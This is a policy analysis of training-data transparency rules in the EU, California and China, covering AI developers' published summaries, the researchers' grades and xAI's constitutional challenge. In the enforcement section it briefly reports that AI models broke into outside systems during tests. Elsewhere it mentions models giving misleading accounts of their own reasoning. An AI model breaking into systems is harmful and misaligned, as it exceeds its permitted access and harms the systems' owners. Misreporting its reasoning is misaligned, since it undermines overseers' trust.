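|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | One of three ranges per modality | Form: number of data points, to "at least two significant figures" |
| Source categories | Six categories, with yes-or-no boxes for most | Form: the same six, as tick-boxes |
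| Named sources | Large public datasets, publicly known private ones, top 10% of crawled domains | Form: no list, but "methods used to obtain and select" the data |
| Domain mix | A general description of the "type of content" | Form: "scope and main characteristics", without shares |
| Synthetic data | Yes or no, modality, and the generating models | Form: "models and methods used", without a share |
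| Copyright | Measures to respect opt-outs | Form: how the developer obtained rights to third-party data, if not already public |
| Filtering | Measures against illegal content | Form: curation and measures against unsuitable sources. Model Report: "all safety mitigations implemented" |
| Compute and model size | Nothing | Form: FLOP and parameters, to two significant figures |
| Comparison with other models | Nothing | Model Report: how the training method and data differ |

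The confidential column is better mainly because it has numbers, but it still has no percentages for the domain mix or synthetic data. The five descriptive fields about data have recommended lengths of 200 to 400 words each, 1,400 words in total. That is enough to explain a filter properly, but an official would struggle to reconstruct a training recipe from it.

The numbers do allow the check that the compute formula makes possible, since the form contains C, N and the size of the dataset. The examples printed in the form can show how it works, although they illustrate separate fields and do not describe one real model. They are 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 7.3 × 10¹⁰ parameters and 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens. If they did belong to one model, the number of tokens processed would be

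D ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁵ / (6 × 7.3 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 5.5 × 10¹³

or 55 trillion, against 15 trillion in the dataset. Either the developer went through the data nearly four times or some of it is missing from the form. The AI Office could look for the answer in the field on the training process, where the form's sample text mentions "passing over the data for a single epoch", an epoch being one complete pass.

The check would catch only large omissions. At two significant figures, a reported 15 trillion tokens could be anything from 14.5 to 15.5 trillion, so a chemistry dataset of 40 billion tokens could be left out without changing the reported figure.

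Developers submit the form only when the AI Office requests it. The Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, ask only for items "strictly necessary" for its work at the time, and then protect any trade secrets. These limits make sense for a regulator that supervises a whole market and has no reason to review most files. An authority that decides on exemptions would need the form for every application, before training starts.

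### What the Model Report adds

Developers of models with systemic risk can also sign the safety chapter of the code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Those who sign must send the AI Office a Model Report without being asked. It must contain "a high-level description" of the model and how the developer built it, "including its training method and data", and explain how these differ from those of the developer's other models on the market. The comparison could reveal more than the description. If a developer reported that its new model differed from the last one mainly in being trained on far more code, the AI Office would know where to test for new abilities.

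The report must also describe every safety mitigation, how well it satisfies the code and what its limits are. The code lists filtering training data as an example of a mitigation, so a developer that relied on a hazardous-content filter would have to explain the filter and its limits. Neither the template nor the form clearly requires that much. However, filtering is optional, and the code's example concerns data that could give a model undesirable tendencies, such as misleading accounts of its own reasoning, and does not mention dangerous knowledge. Signatories must provide a detailed description of their mitigations on request and keep this documentation for at least ten years after release.

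The deadline is the day the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report first. The interim report must justify the release and describe any major changes in the risk landscape, but it can omit the descriptions of the training data and the filters. The AI Office might therefore receive those descriptions three weeks after the public starts using the model.

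In the Model Report, the developer also has to outline the "techniques and assets" it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months, and how future versions may differ in capabilities. The outline could cover new training data, though the code does not specifically mention it. This outline is the closest thing the EU collects to a declaration before training.

### Enforcement, and changes to the law in 2026

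The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, and they include the public summaries (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

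The template has not changed. In the notice, the Commission left open a review before enforcement began, but its official template page still offers only the version of 24 July 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products. It rolled back nothing already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, and the duty to publish a summary had applied since August 2025.

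The status of the Code of Practice is less settled. The Commission treats it as a practical tool for compliance, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that only harmonised standards create a legal presumption that a developer has complied. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. A developer who fills in the Model Documentation Form perfectly could still, in principle, be challenged over compliance with Annex XI.

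The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the summary template correctly, but it will not check work by work whether particular content was in the training data. If a developer left out one sensitive dataset, officials would have little besides the developer's other documents to check the summary against. An employee might tell them about the omission. The Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI developers, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

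## What developers have published under the EU rule

The duty to publish a summary took effect in August 2025, but for months the largest developers did not use the template. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes the training data passage in Google's Gemini 3 Pro model card as an example of what they published instead. In March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published any summaries, according to Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026).

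The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has the fullest count of published summaries. It had found five by January 2026. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports 39 by early August. The lab's current list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has 80 summaries, along with 46 models that in the lab's preliminary view need a summary and don't have one. The count grew as enforcement approached and began in August, so the prospect of a fine seems to have influenced developers more than the duty itself.

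### OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long. OpenAI dated it 2 September 2026, one day before putting the model on the EU market. OpenAI ticked the top size range for all four modalities: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than 1 billion images, and more than 1 million hours each of audio and video. The summary describes the text as including "general web content, reference materials, technical documentation, source code, and other text", which would fit almost any large language model.

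OpenAI used data from all six source categories. It names only one public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl, and doesn't say which snapshots it used. The AI Accountability Lab found the same omission in most summaries. Common Crawl releases new snapshots periodically, so a reader who doesn't know which ones a developer used can't look up the pages a model learned from.

The template requires a list of domain names for the pages that OpenAI's own crawler collected. OpenAI instead lists kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". It gives the collection period as March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so someone else presumably collected the earliest pages, but the only crawler listed in the summary is OpenAI's GPTBot.

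OpenAI ticked "other" rather than "yes" or "no" for licensed data, explaining that its partnerships may include access to private archives. An official could not tell from this whether a licensed archive was used to train GPT-6 Astra, or what the archive contained. OpenAI answered "no" to using data from conversations with the model and "yes" to using data from its other products, including ChatGPT. The "no" may be true simply because hardly anyone outside the company had used the model before its release.

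The section on synthetic data is more informative. OpenAI generated text, images, video and audio with its own earlier models, including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. It also used unnamed specialised models, both internal and third-party, to write examples for purposes such as reasoning, coding and safety. OpenAI gives no amounts, so readers can't tell whether synthetic data made up 1% or 60% of the training data.

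Readers cannot trace the synthetic data much further back, because OpenAI does not specify which versions of GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.4 generated it, and the AI Accountability Lab has not found summaries for every version. The lab has found a summary for GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.6, it has found one for Luna but none for Sol or Terra, and for GPT-5.4, it has found only the one for Nano.

OpenAI's answers on filtering are the least useful for an exemption. The company describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety" without explaining what it counted as unsafe. It says its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules and automatic classifiers. It left the optional box for other information about data processing empty, so readers can't tell whether it removed papers on dangerous viruses.

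Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that such rules do not reveal the practices, standards and reasons that shape an AI system. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra supports this, since it mentions quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering but does not give the standard OpenAI applied in any of them.

### Three OpenAI summaries side by side

OpenAI has also published summaries for two earlier models, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026). If the dates on them are right, both came late, the first more than seven months after its model went on the market and the second three months after.

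| Field | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the EU market | 11 December 2025 | 23 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| Date of summary | 30 July 2026 | 29 July 2026 | 2 September 2026 |
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens | Same | Same |
| Images | More than 1 billion | Same | Same |
| Audio | More than 1 million hours | Same | Same |
| Video | 10,000 to 1 million hours | More than 1 million hours | More than 1 million hours |
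| Latest data | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 August 2026 |
| Period of crawling | 2018 to August 2025 | 2018 to December 2025 | March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Named public dataset | Common Crawl | Same | Same |
| Named generating models | GPT-5, o-series, GPT-4 family | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 |

Apart from the models' names, the rest of the wording is the same in all three, including the descriptions of each type of content, the languages, the private datasets, the kinds of site crawled and the measures against illegal content.

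The change in the video range could reflect a small increase, such as from 900,000 hours to 1.1 million, or a large one, such as from 20,000 hours to 50 million. The crawling period starts about five years earlier for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. It may have added old pages or counted the same pages differently.

OpenAI's summaries also leave the date of the latest data unclear. In each one, OpenAI writes that it collected "some data" no later than the date given, which, read literally, doesn't rule out that it collected other data later.

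### Could a reader have predicted the models' capabilities?

OpenAI gave the same answers for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in every field on the size and type of content, so a ranking based on those fields would treat the two as equals, whatever their test scores. It would be surprising if they were equal, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 19 weeks after GPT-5.5 as the start of a new generation. The dates in the summaries put the three models in order, but so do their public release dates.

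The names of the generating models are the best clue to the quality of the synthetic data. If GPT-5.5 is better than GPT-5.4, then GPT-6 Astra was trained on the output of a better model than GPT-5.5 was. But the clue is weak without each model's share of the data. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI names both "o-series models" and "GPT-4 family models". In Lorica's comparison, the o-series model o3 scored well above GPT-4o, and the reader can't tell whether most of GPT-5.2's synthetic data came from models like o3 or models like GPT-4o.

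Comparing the three summaries shows that a developer can release a new generation of frontier model without changing anything it tells the public about the content of its training data. The sample is small, though, and the summaries aren't independent. OpenAI dated the two older ones a day apart and evidently reused the text for GPT-6 Astra, so the three are little more than one document with different dates. Identical wording doesn't show that the data was identical, or that a fuller summary would be equally uninformative. The comparison also can't measure how much of a change in capability went unreported, because that would require scores for all three models on the same tests, and the summaries contain none.

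A comparison across companies gives stronger evidence on the size ranges. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard compared 11 models' summaries in mid-2026 and found that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark were all in the top range for text. SmolLM3, a free model with 3 billion parameters that is far weaker than the other three, was in the same range.

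The compute formula gives an idea of how different these runs can be. With 3 billion parameters and just over 10 trillion tokens, SmolLM3 would have needed about

C ≈ 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP

A frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses more than 500 times as much compute as SmolLM3's pretraining, but both developers would tick the same box in the EU template. Under MIRI's draft treaty, SmolLM3's pretraining would need approval, while the frontier run would be illegal without a carveout.

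Maynard did find some fields that differ between models. Google, Meta and OpenAI list images, audio and video in their summaries, while the open developers list only text. OpenAI and Meta report training on user data, and the open developers report none. An official could use the modality field to ask, for example, why a model for reading medical notes needed a million hours of video.

### What open developers disclose

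Some smaller developers have filled in the same template much more thoroughly. The Swiss AI Initiative, a public research programme, published one PDF for its Apertus models, in which it answered every field and marked those that did not apply. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Dick Blankvoort, Harshvardhan Pandit and Maximilian Gahntz gave the summary full marks for transparency in six of eight sections. They deducted points elsewhere, partly because some answers contained irrelevant information.

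Hugging Face, a company that hosts free AI models, also scored well for SmolLM3, with 96% for transparency on public datasets. Its section on synthetic data scored much lower, with 60% for transparency and zero for usefulness. The company left out the field for models that generate synthetic data and are on the market, and put the information in the next field, which is for models that are not on the market. The summary was also an interactive web page that the researchers found hard to save, and Maynard had to extract the completed template from the page's source code.

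These developers had an easier task than OpenAI. Maynard reports that neither Apertus nor SmolLM3 used commercial licences, user data or the developer's own crawler. They relied on public datasets, which anyone can download and count. An official could therefore use the summary to find the data and calculate the domain mix without asking the developer. That would not be possible for a model trained on hospital records, even if the developer completed the form carefully.

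Even an excellent summary can cover models with very different capabilities. The Apertus summary covers four models, two with 8 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. The larger pair needed nearly nine times as much computing as the smaller pair if both processed the same number of tokens. The summary has no field for the number of parameters, so an official would have to get it from another document.

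### How researchers graded the summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz divided the template into 242 checks, which they call metrics. For example, they split the field for the developer's name and contact details into two metrics. They score each metric 1 if the answer is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not, then multiply the score by a weight for importance. A partly sufficient answer with a weight of 3 and a sufficient one with a weight of 1 would together score 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%.

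They then combine the metrics into a transparency grade, which covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness grade, which covers whether people can find and understand it. Blankvoort and Pandit did the scoring, one grading each summary and the other verifying it.

The AI Accountability Lab has graded 64 of the 80 summaries with this method and is still working on the other 16. These are some of the results:

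| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

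Pleias, a French company that makes small models from openly available data, got the best grades. Microsoft's Phi-4 got the worst pair of grades. The researchers found its document in the model's online repository and weren't sure that Microsoft had intended it as the legally required summary. The document lacked whole sections, and Microsoft answered one question about data sources by writing that it follows the laws on personal information.

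The problems with OpenAI's summaries are common. When the AI Accountability Lab reviewed the summaries in August, it found that no developer had named the websites it crawled. Reddit had sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summary had no information about crawled domains. Anthropic also used the same vague wording as OpenAI about "some data" collected up to a date. It did publish separate summaries for models in the same family, which often showed important differences, whereas Google used single documents for whole families, such as Gemini Pro, even where the models' training differed significantly.

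An authority deciding on exemptions should be careful with these grades, because they measure how well a developer has filled in a form, and the researchers cannot check the answers against the training data. The researchers also skip questions that do not apply, so a developer that used fewer kinds of source has fewer chances to lose points. Bria AI, which trained its Bria 3.2 model only on licensed data, scored 95% for usefulness in the first assessment, although the template requires very little information about licensed data.

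The researchers chose the weights themselves and counted optional fields as compulsory to reward extra detail. Blankvoort and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested the method with rightsholders, developers or the AI Office. Mozilla, which funded the work, had also helped draft the stricter alternative to the Commission's template. These limitations don't make the low grades wrong, and anyone can open the documents and confirm that the domain names are missing. But the method measures how useful the summaries are to people enforcing their rights, and an official worried about dangerous capabilities would weight the fields differently.

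Developers have said little in reply. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv in January that they were working on understanding the requirements, and Mistral did not respond. The researchers asked four developers to discuss their first grades, but only the Apertus team had answered by the time the researchers wrote the paper. The team confirmed the problems found in its summary and promised to take them into account in the next one.

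### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 that were partly about these summaries. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that officials asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

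Developers of the most advanced models received separate questions about security. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Mätzler, who represents developers, also reports extra questions about models with systemic risk. Neither account suggests that the AI Office asked about domain mix, the share of synthetic data or the filtering of dangerous biology content. So far, officials have treated training data mainly as a copyright issue and have addressed danger through questions about security and testing.

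A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, then a fine for not responding. The AI Accountability Lab still describes the AI Office's inquiry into the summaries as ongoing. Since August, attention has moved to AI models that broke into outside systems during tests. In October, Euronews treated those incidents, rather than missing summaries, as the first test of enforcement (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

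### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures more broadly what AI companies disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, 20 of them about data. The average score fell to about 41 points from 58 the year before, but the researchers had also made several questions harder, so the fall probably exaggerates how much companies changed. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

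Unlike the EU template, the index covers the composition of the data by domain, the five largest sources of synthetic data by volume, the main purpose of each, and whether anyone outside the company has direct access to the data. These items would work well in a data declaration, and some companies disclose far more of them than others. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies selling mainly to businesses scored about five times as many points as the rest on data, computing and other inputs.

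IBM received 95 points, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney received 14 each. Yet the AI Accountability Lab lists four of IBM's later Granite models among those without a summary. A company's general openness is therefore a poor guide to whether it has met a particular legal duty. The index was published before the OpenAI summaries and scored OpenAI on o3 and Anthropic on Claude 4, so it can't show whether the EU rule has improved disclosure since.

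One of its findings is that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. A model trained on the test questions and answers can score well by remembering them, which overstates its ability to solve new problems. An authority that planned to test a model after an exempted run could ask the developer to search the training data for the test questions and report in the declaration how many it found. The authority could also keep some test questions secret so that developers could not train on them.

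## California's disclosure law and xAI's trade-secret challenge

California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers to publish training data summaries since 1 January 2026. The law covers generative AI systems that the public in California can use, whether free or paid. Under California Civil Code section 3111, developers must post the information on their websites before each release or substantial modification. The requirement applies to systems released since the start of 2022.

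xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is asking the courts to block the law because it regards facts about its training data as trade secrets. If rivals could use such facts to build better models, officials might be able to use them to judge how capable a model will be.

### The twelve items

The law requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets, covering at least twelve items. Six of them would be useful in a declaration for an exempted run:

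| Item in AB 2013 | Possible use for an exempted run | What the developer can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Shows where sensitive material may have come from | The share from each source |
| How the datasets further the system's purpose | Officials can compare it with the purpose of the exemption | Why the developer chose one dataset over another |
| Number of data points | A rough check against the compute formula, if the unit is tokens | Exact figures, since ranges are enough |
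| Types of data points | Shows, for example, whether the data includes video | The domain mix |
| Cleaning, processing or modification, and the reasons for it | Could include a hazardous-content filter | How much dangerous material the filter missed |
| Use of synthetic data | Prompts questions about distillation | The amount, and the generating model |

The other six cover intellectual property, purchases and licences, personal information, aggregate consumer information, the period of collection and the dates of first use. They matter more to authors and people worried about privacy than to an official assessing a dangerous capability.

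California's disclosure item on data cleaning is broader than the EU template's field on illegal content because the developer must explain why it processed the data. But California has no template, so each developer decides how much to write.

The law exempts systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to operate aircraft, and national security or defence systems available only to federal bodies. A moratorium might well exempt training runs for some of these systems, and the authority would still need to know what data those runs used. The law also does not cover models that stay inside the laboratory.

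### What OpenAI published

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded by grouping the data for all its systems into broad categories, including public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Because this description covers every system at once, an official could not use it to tell a small model from a frontier one.

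OpenAI also says it began collecting data around 2018, roughly five years after the crawling start date in its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra. An official who had both documents could at least ask OpenAI to explain the difference.

xAI posted its own disclosure on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued. It also names only broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. xAI says that this version reveals no trade secrets, but fears that California will demand more.

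### xAI's case

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and its methods of cleaning and refining them. A rival that knew the sources could collect the same data. If it knew the sizes, it could work out what it lacked, and from the cleaning methods it could learn which data xAI believes improves a model most. xAI also says that its mixture of public and non-public data and its balance of text, images and audio would be extremely valuable to competitors.

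Its example is an AI model for legal work. Every developer knows about the websites of federal and state courts, but fewer may think of using Justia, a free legal website, or assembling a private collection of briefs on common legal questions. A developer who published a list of its data sources would reveal the less obvious ones it had found.

xAI argues that California's disclosure law violates the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation. It reasons that the owner of a trade secret has the right to keep others from using it, that publication ends that right, and that California offers no payment. xAI adds that it began investing in its data in early 2023, before legislators introduced the bill, and that the law gives it no way to mark anything as confidential.

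xAI's second claim is that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech, since the amendment also protects the choice not to state a fact. The company wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the law is closely fitted to a compelling interest. It argues that consumers learn more from tests of a finished model than from a list of its inputs.

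xAI also calls the law unconstitutionally vague, since it does not define "dataset" and a high-level summary might be 100 words or 100 pages. As PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports, the company asked whether it could simply name "the Internet" as a source. An authority writing rules for exempted runs could avoid that dispute by specifying the fields and the units.

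### The ruling of March 2026 and the appeal

On 4 March 2026, federal district judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that xAI faced a credible risk of enforcement and could sue, but found that the company had not shown it was likely to win. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains his reasoning on each claim.

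The property claim failed at this stage because xAI described the industry instead of its own data. It did not allege that its datasets were unique, that they were much larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were unusual. It acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but a company has to identify a secret specifically enough to distinguish it from general knowledge in the field.

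xAI came closer on speech. Bernal treated the summaries as probable commercial speech, because they help people decide whether to use a product, and applied intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, the state must directly advance a substantial interest without demanding more than necessary. He thought it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries, but there was too little evidence to settle whether California was asking for too much. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win this claim, which is not enough for an injunction. On vagueness, he observed that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

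The ruling did not establish that the law is constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. According to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision by 28 November, and developers still had to comply.

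Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a ruling for xAI under strict scrutiny could put nearly any disclosure law at risk. A ruling for xAI on property or vagueness grounds would probably do less damage to other disclosure laws.

### Does commercial value reveal capability?

xAI's argument depends on a link between data and capability. If a rival could read the mixture and train a better model, the mixture must contain some information about what makes a model good. xAI draws the connection itself, citing its models' high benchmark scores as evidence of the value of its datasets.

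A rival and an official would use the information for different purposes, though. The rival usually sees the data mix when the model is already available to test. Suppose a released model does unusually well in chemistry, and its developer discloses that 6% of the training tokens were chemistry papers. A rival that had used 1% could train small models with 2%, 4% and 6% and see whether their scores rose. An official who reads "6% chemistry" on an application has no model to test yet. The figure is a good reason to ask why the developer wants so much chemistry, but it does not show whether the model will be able to plan a difficult synthesis.

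The recipe may also be valuable for reasons that have little to do with capability. A list of sources saves a competitor the work of finding them, and a better cleaning method may produce the same model for less money. Orr notes that copyright lawsuits have also given developers a reason to be opaque about their data.

The case is weak evidence that the data mixture is valuable, because xAI gave the court no specifics about its own. AB 2013 also doesn't expressly require developers to disclose the share of each type of data, so they can comply without publishing their mixture. OpenAI and Anthropic posted disclosures without suing, but neither published a full recipe, so their choice not to sue is little evidence of how valuable one is.

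xAI also argues that consumers cannot tell which of two models is better from the sources or sizes of their datasets. This is consistent with its fear of competitors, who have the expertise to interpret the information. An authority could hire people with the same expertise, and with enough computing it could train small models on an applicant's proposed mixture, as a rival would. Experiments with published recipes are a better guide than a lawsuit to how much it would learn.

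A summary may be better at revealing weaknesses. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports California, compares the law to an ingredient label. One of its examples is a diagnostic model trained only on scans of patients over a certain age, which might miss dangerous symptoms in younger people. The example is convincing for a narrow medical model, and an authority could use it to question a medical application. It is less helpful for a general model trained on trillions of tokens, whose data probably includes something on almost every subject.

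The comparison with food also overstates what AB 2013 requires. American food labels list ingredients in order of weight, while a developer in California can list its sources in any order.

### Confidential filing and leaks between states

A developer applying for an exemption could file its recipe with the authority instead of publishing it, which would answer much of xAI's complaint about competitors. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points to SB 53, another California AI law, which lets developers remove trade secrets from public documents and keeps them out of the government's own reports. He calls such provisions a safety valve. The EU similarly keeps some of its data fields confidential.

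The property claim would also be weaker. Sokhansanj explains that it depends on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality under the law when it developed the information. xAI relies on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court case about data that a company had submitted to register pesticides. The Court found no taking of data submitted after the law had made clear how officials could use and disclose it. A developer applying for an exemption would likewise know the conditions and get permission to train in return. It might still have a claim over datasets built before the moratorium, when it had no reason to expect the rule.

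Confidential filing protects a developer less if the authority includes inspectors from a rival state, as it would under MIRI's draft treaty. A developer could sue if an official leaked its recipe to another American company, and could ask a court to stop that company from using it. But if an inspector passed the recipe to a state laboratory abroad, the developer might never find out, and an American court could do little.

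The authority could copy some of the precautions xAI describes, such as giving employees access only to the datasets they need, ending that access when the project no longer requires it, and using security alerts. These would help protect files, but not figures an inspector can remember. The authority would also hold declarations from every applicant, so one careless or disloyal official could expose more recipes than a leak from any single company.

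A foreign laboratory with enough chips could test a leaked mixture and improve on it, so it might gain more from the mixture than the authority did. One precaution would be to show foreign inspectors rounded shares, such as "about 30% code", unless the decision depended on a more exact figure. Rounding would do less to protect an unusual source, because its name alone might be valuable.

### Why the data is there

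Even a complete and accurate list of a dataset's contents would leave out much of what an official needs. Orr argues that knowing what is in a dataset reveals little about why it is there or how anyone could contest the choice. Developers improvise many decisions as they build datasets, then describe the process as if it had been orderly. He gives the example of web crawlers. Outsiders don't know how the big laboratories' crawlers find new pages or decide which to collect first, and research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites.

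AB 2013 requires developers to explain how their datasets further the system's purpose and why they cleaned the data, but their answers can be uninformative. xAI asks whether it could satisfy the purpose requirement by stating that the data makes its models more effective, which would be true of almost any data a developer chose to keep.

If a data declaration had a field for reasons, the entries would have to be more specific. For each large or sensitive dataset, the developer could state what it expects the data to improve, what evidence it has, and which alternatives it rejected. Suppose an applicant wants to train a medical model on data that is 4% virology papers. The reason "To answer doctors' questions about infections" fits the exemption. If the applicant instead writes "We raised the share from 1% because small models became better at correcting laboratory procedures", that is grounds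 to refuse the run or test the model for that skill. The second entry contains the developer's own forecast of a capability, which the percentage alone would not reveal.

Applicants would prefer to give the first answer. The authority could make it riskier to give false reasons by asking for the results of the small-scale tests and for notes written when the developer made the choice, which are harder to revise later. Some honest answers would be unimpressive, such as "we used the same mix as last time", and officials should accept them for ordinary data.

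A developer's reasons for using each dataset would also be more sensitive than the list of contents. xAI objects that having to describe the datasets' purpose might force it to disclose how it values individual datasets, which is close to what the authority would want to know. The reasons would therefore go in the confidential filing, with access limited to the officials deciding on the run.

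## China's rules: numerical limits and sampled checks

China sets numerical limits on what training data may contain, whereas California lets developers decide how much to write about their data. A developer in China may not train on a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful, and must test the whole corpus by sampling it. An authority could limit dangerous content in an exempted run the same way, but the Chinese limits mostly concern political and social content, which is much more common than instructions for making a weapon.

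### The limits

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them jointly with six other regulators, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). Training data must come from "legitimate sources" and developers may not infringe intellectual property rights, according to the law firm Covington (2023). The measures also require steps to prevent discrimination when training data is chosen. They do not cover research or tools that the public cannot use, so, like the EU and California rules, they would miss a model that stays in the laboratory.

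The numbers come from technical standards. They first appeared in TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Two national standards from the State Administration for Market Regulation with the same figures took effect on 1 November 2025. GB/T 45654, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), covers generative AI services in general. GB/T 45652, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), covers only the data for pretraining and fine-tuning.

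| Check in GB/T 45654 | What the developer examines | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Before collecting from a source | A random sample of the source | At most 5% illegal or harmful, or the developer may not collect it |
| After collecting | A random sample of the data from each source | At most 5%, or the developer may not train on it |
| Manual check | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% must pass |
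| Automatic check | At least 10% of the data of each type, using keywords or classifiers | At least 98% must pass |

Developers must also filter all the data before training. The last two checks test how well the filtering worked, and a text corpus can pass the manual check with 160 bad items out of 4,000. The standard doesn't explain why the automatic check has a higher pass mark. Presumably software detects fewer problems than a human reader does, so the same corpus scores higher.

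A "source" can be a website's domain name, a data supplier or an entire open dataset, and the choice can change which data a developer must reject. Suppose an open dataset contains 100 websites of equal size, and four of them consist entirely of banned material. The dataset passes because only 4% of it is banned material. If the developer had collected the sites separately, it would have had to reject those four.

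GB/T 45652 also requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type. Read literally, this allows no more than 100 sources of English text. A developer that had crawled millions of websites could comply only by treating the crawl as a single source. If it also treated the crawl as a single source for the 5% limit, the average would hide the worst sites.

### What counts as harmful

The official term is "illegal and unhealthy information", and GB/T 45654 defines it mainly by a list of 29 risks in four groups:

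- Eight risks concern violations of "socialist core values". They include inciting people to subvert state power, harming the national image, promoting separatism or terrorism, and spreading pornography or false and harmful information.
- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender or occupation.
- Five are commercial, such as infringing intellectual property or revealing trade secrets.
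- Seven concern the rights of individuals, including their health, reputation and privacy.

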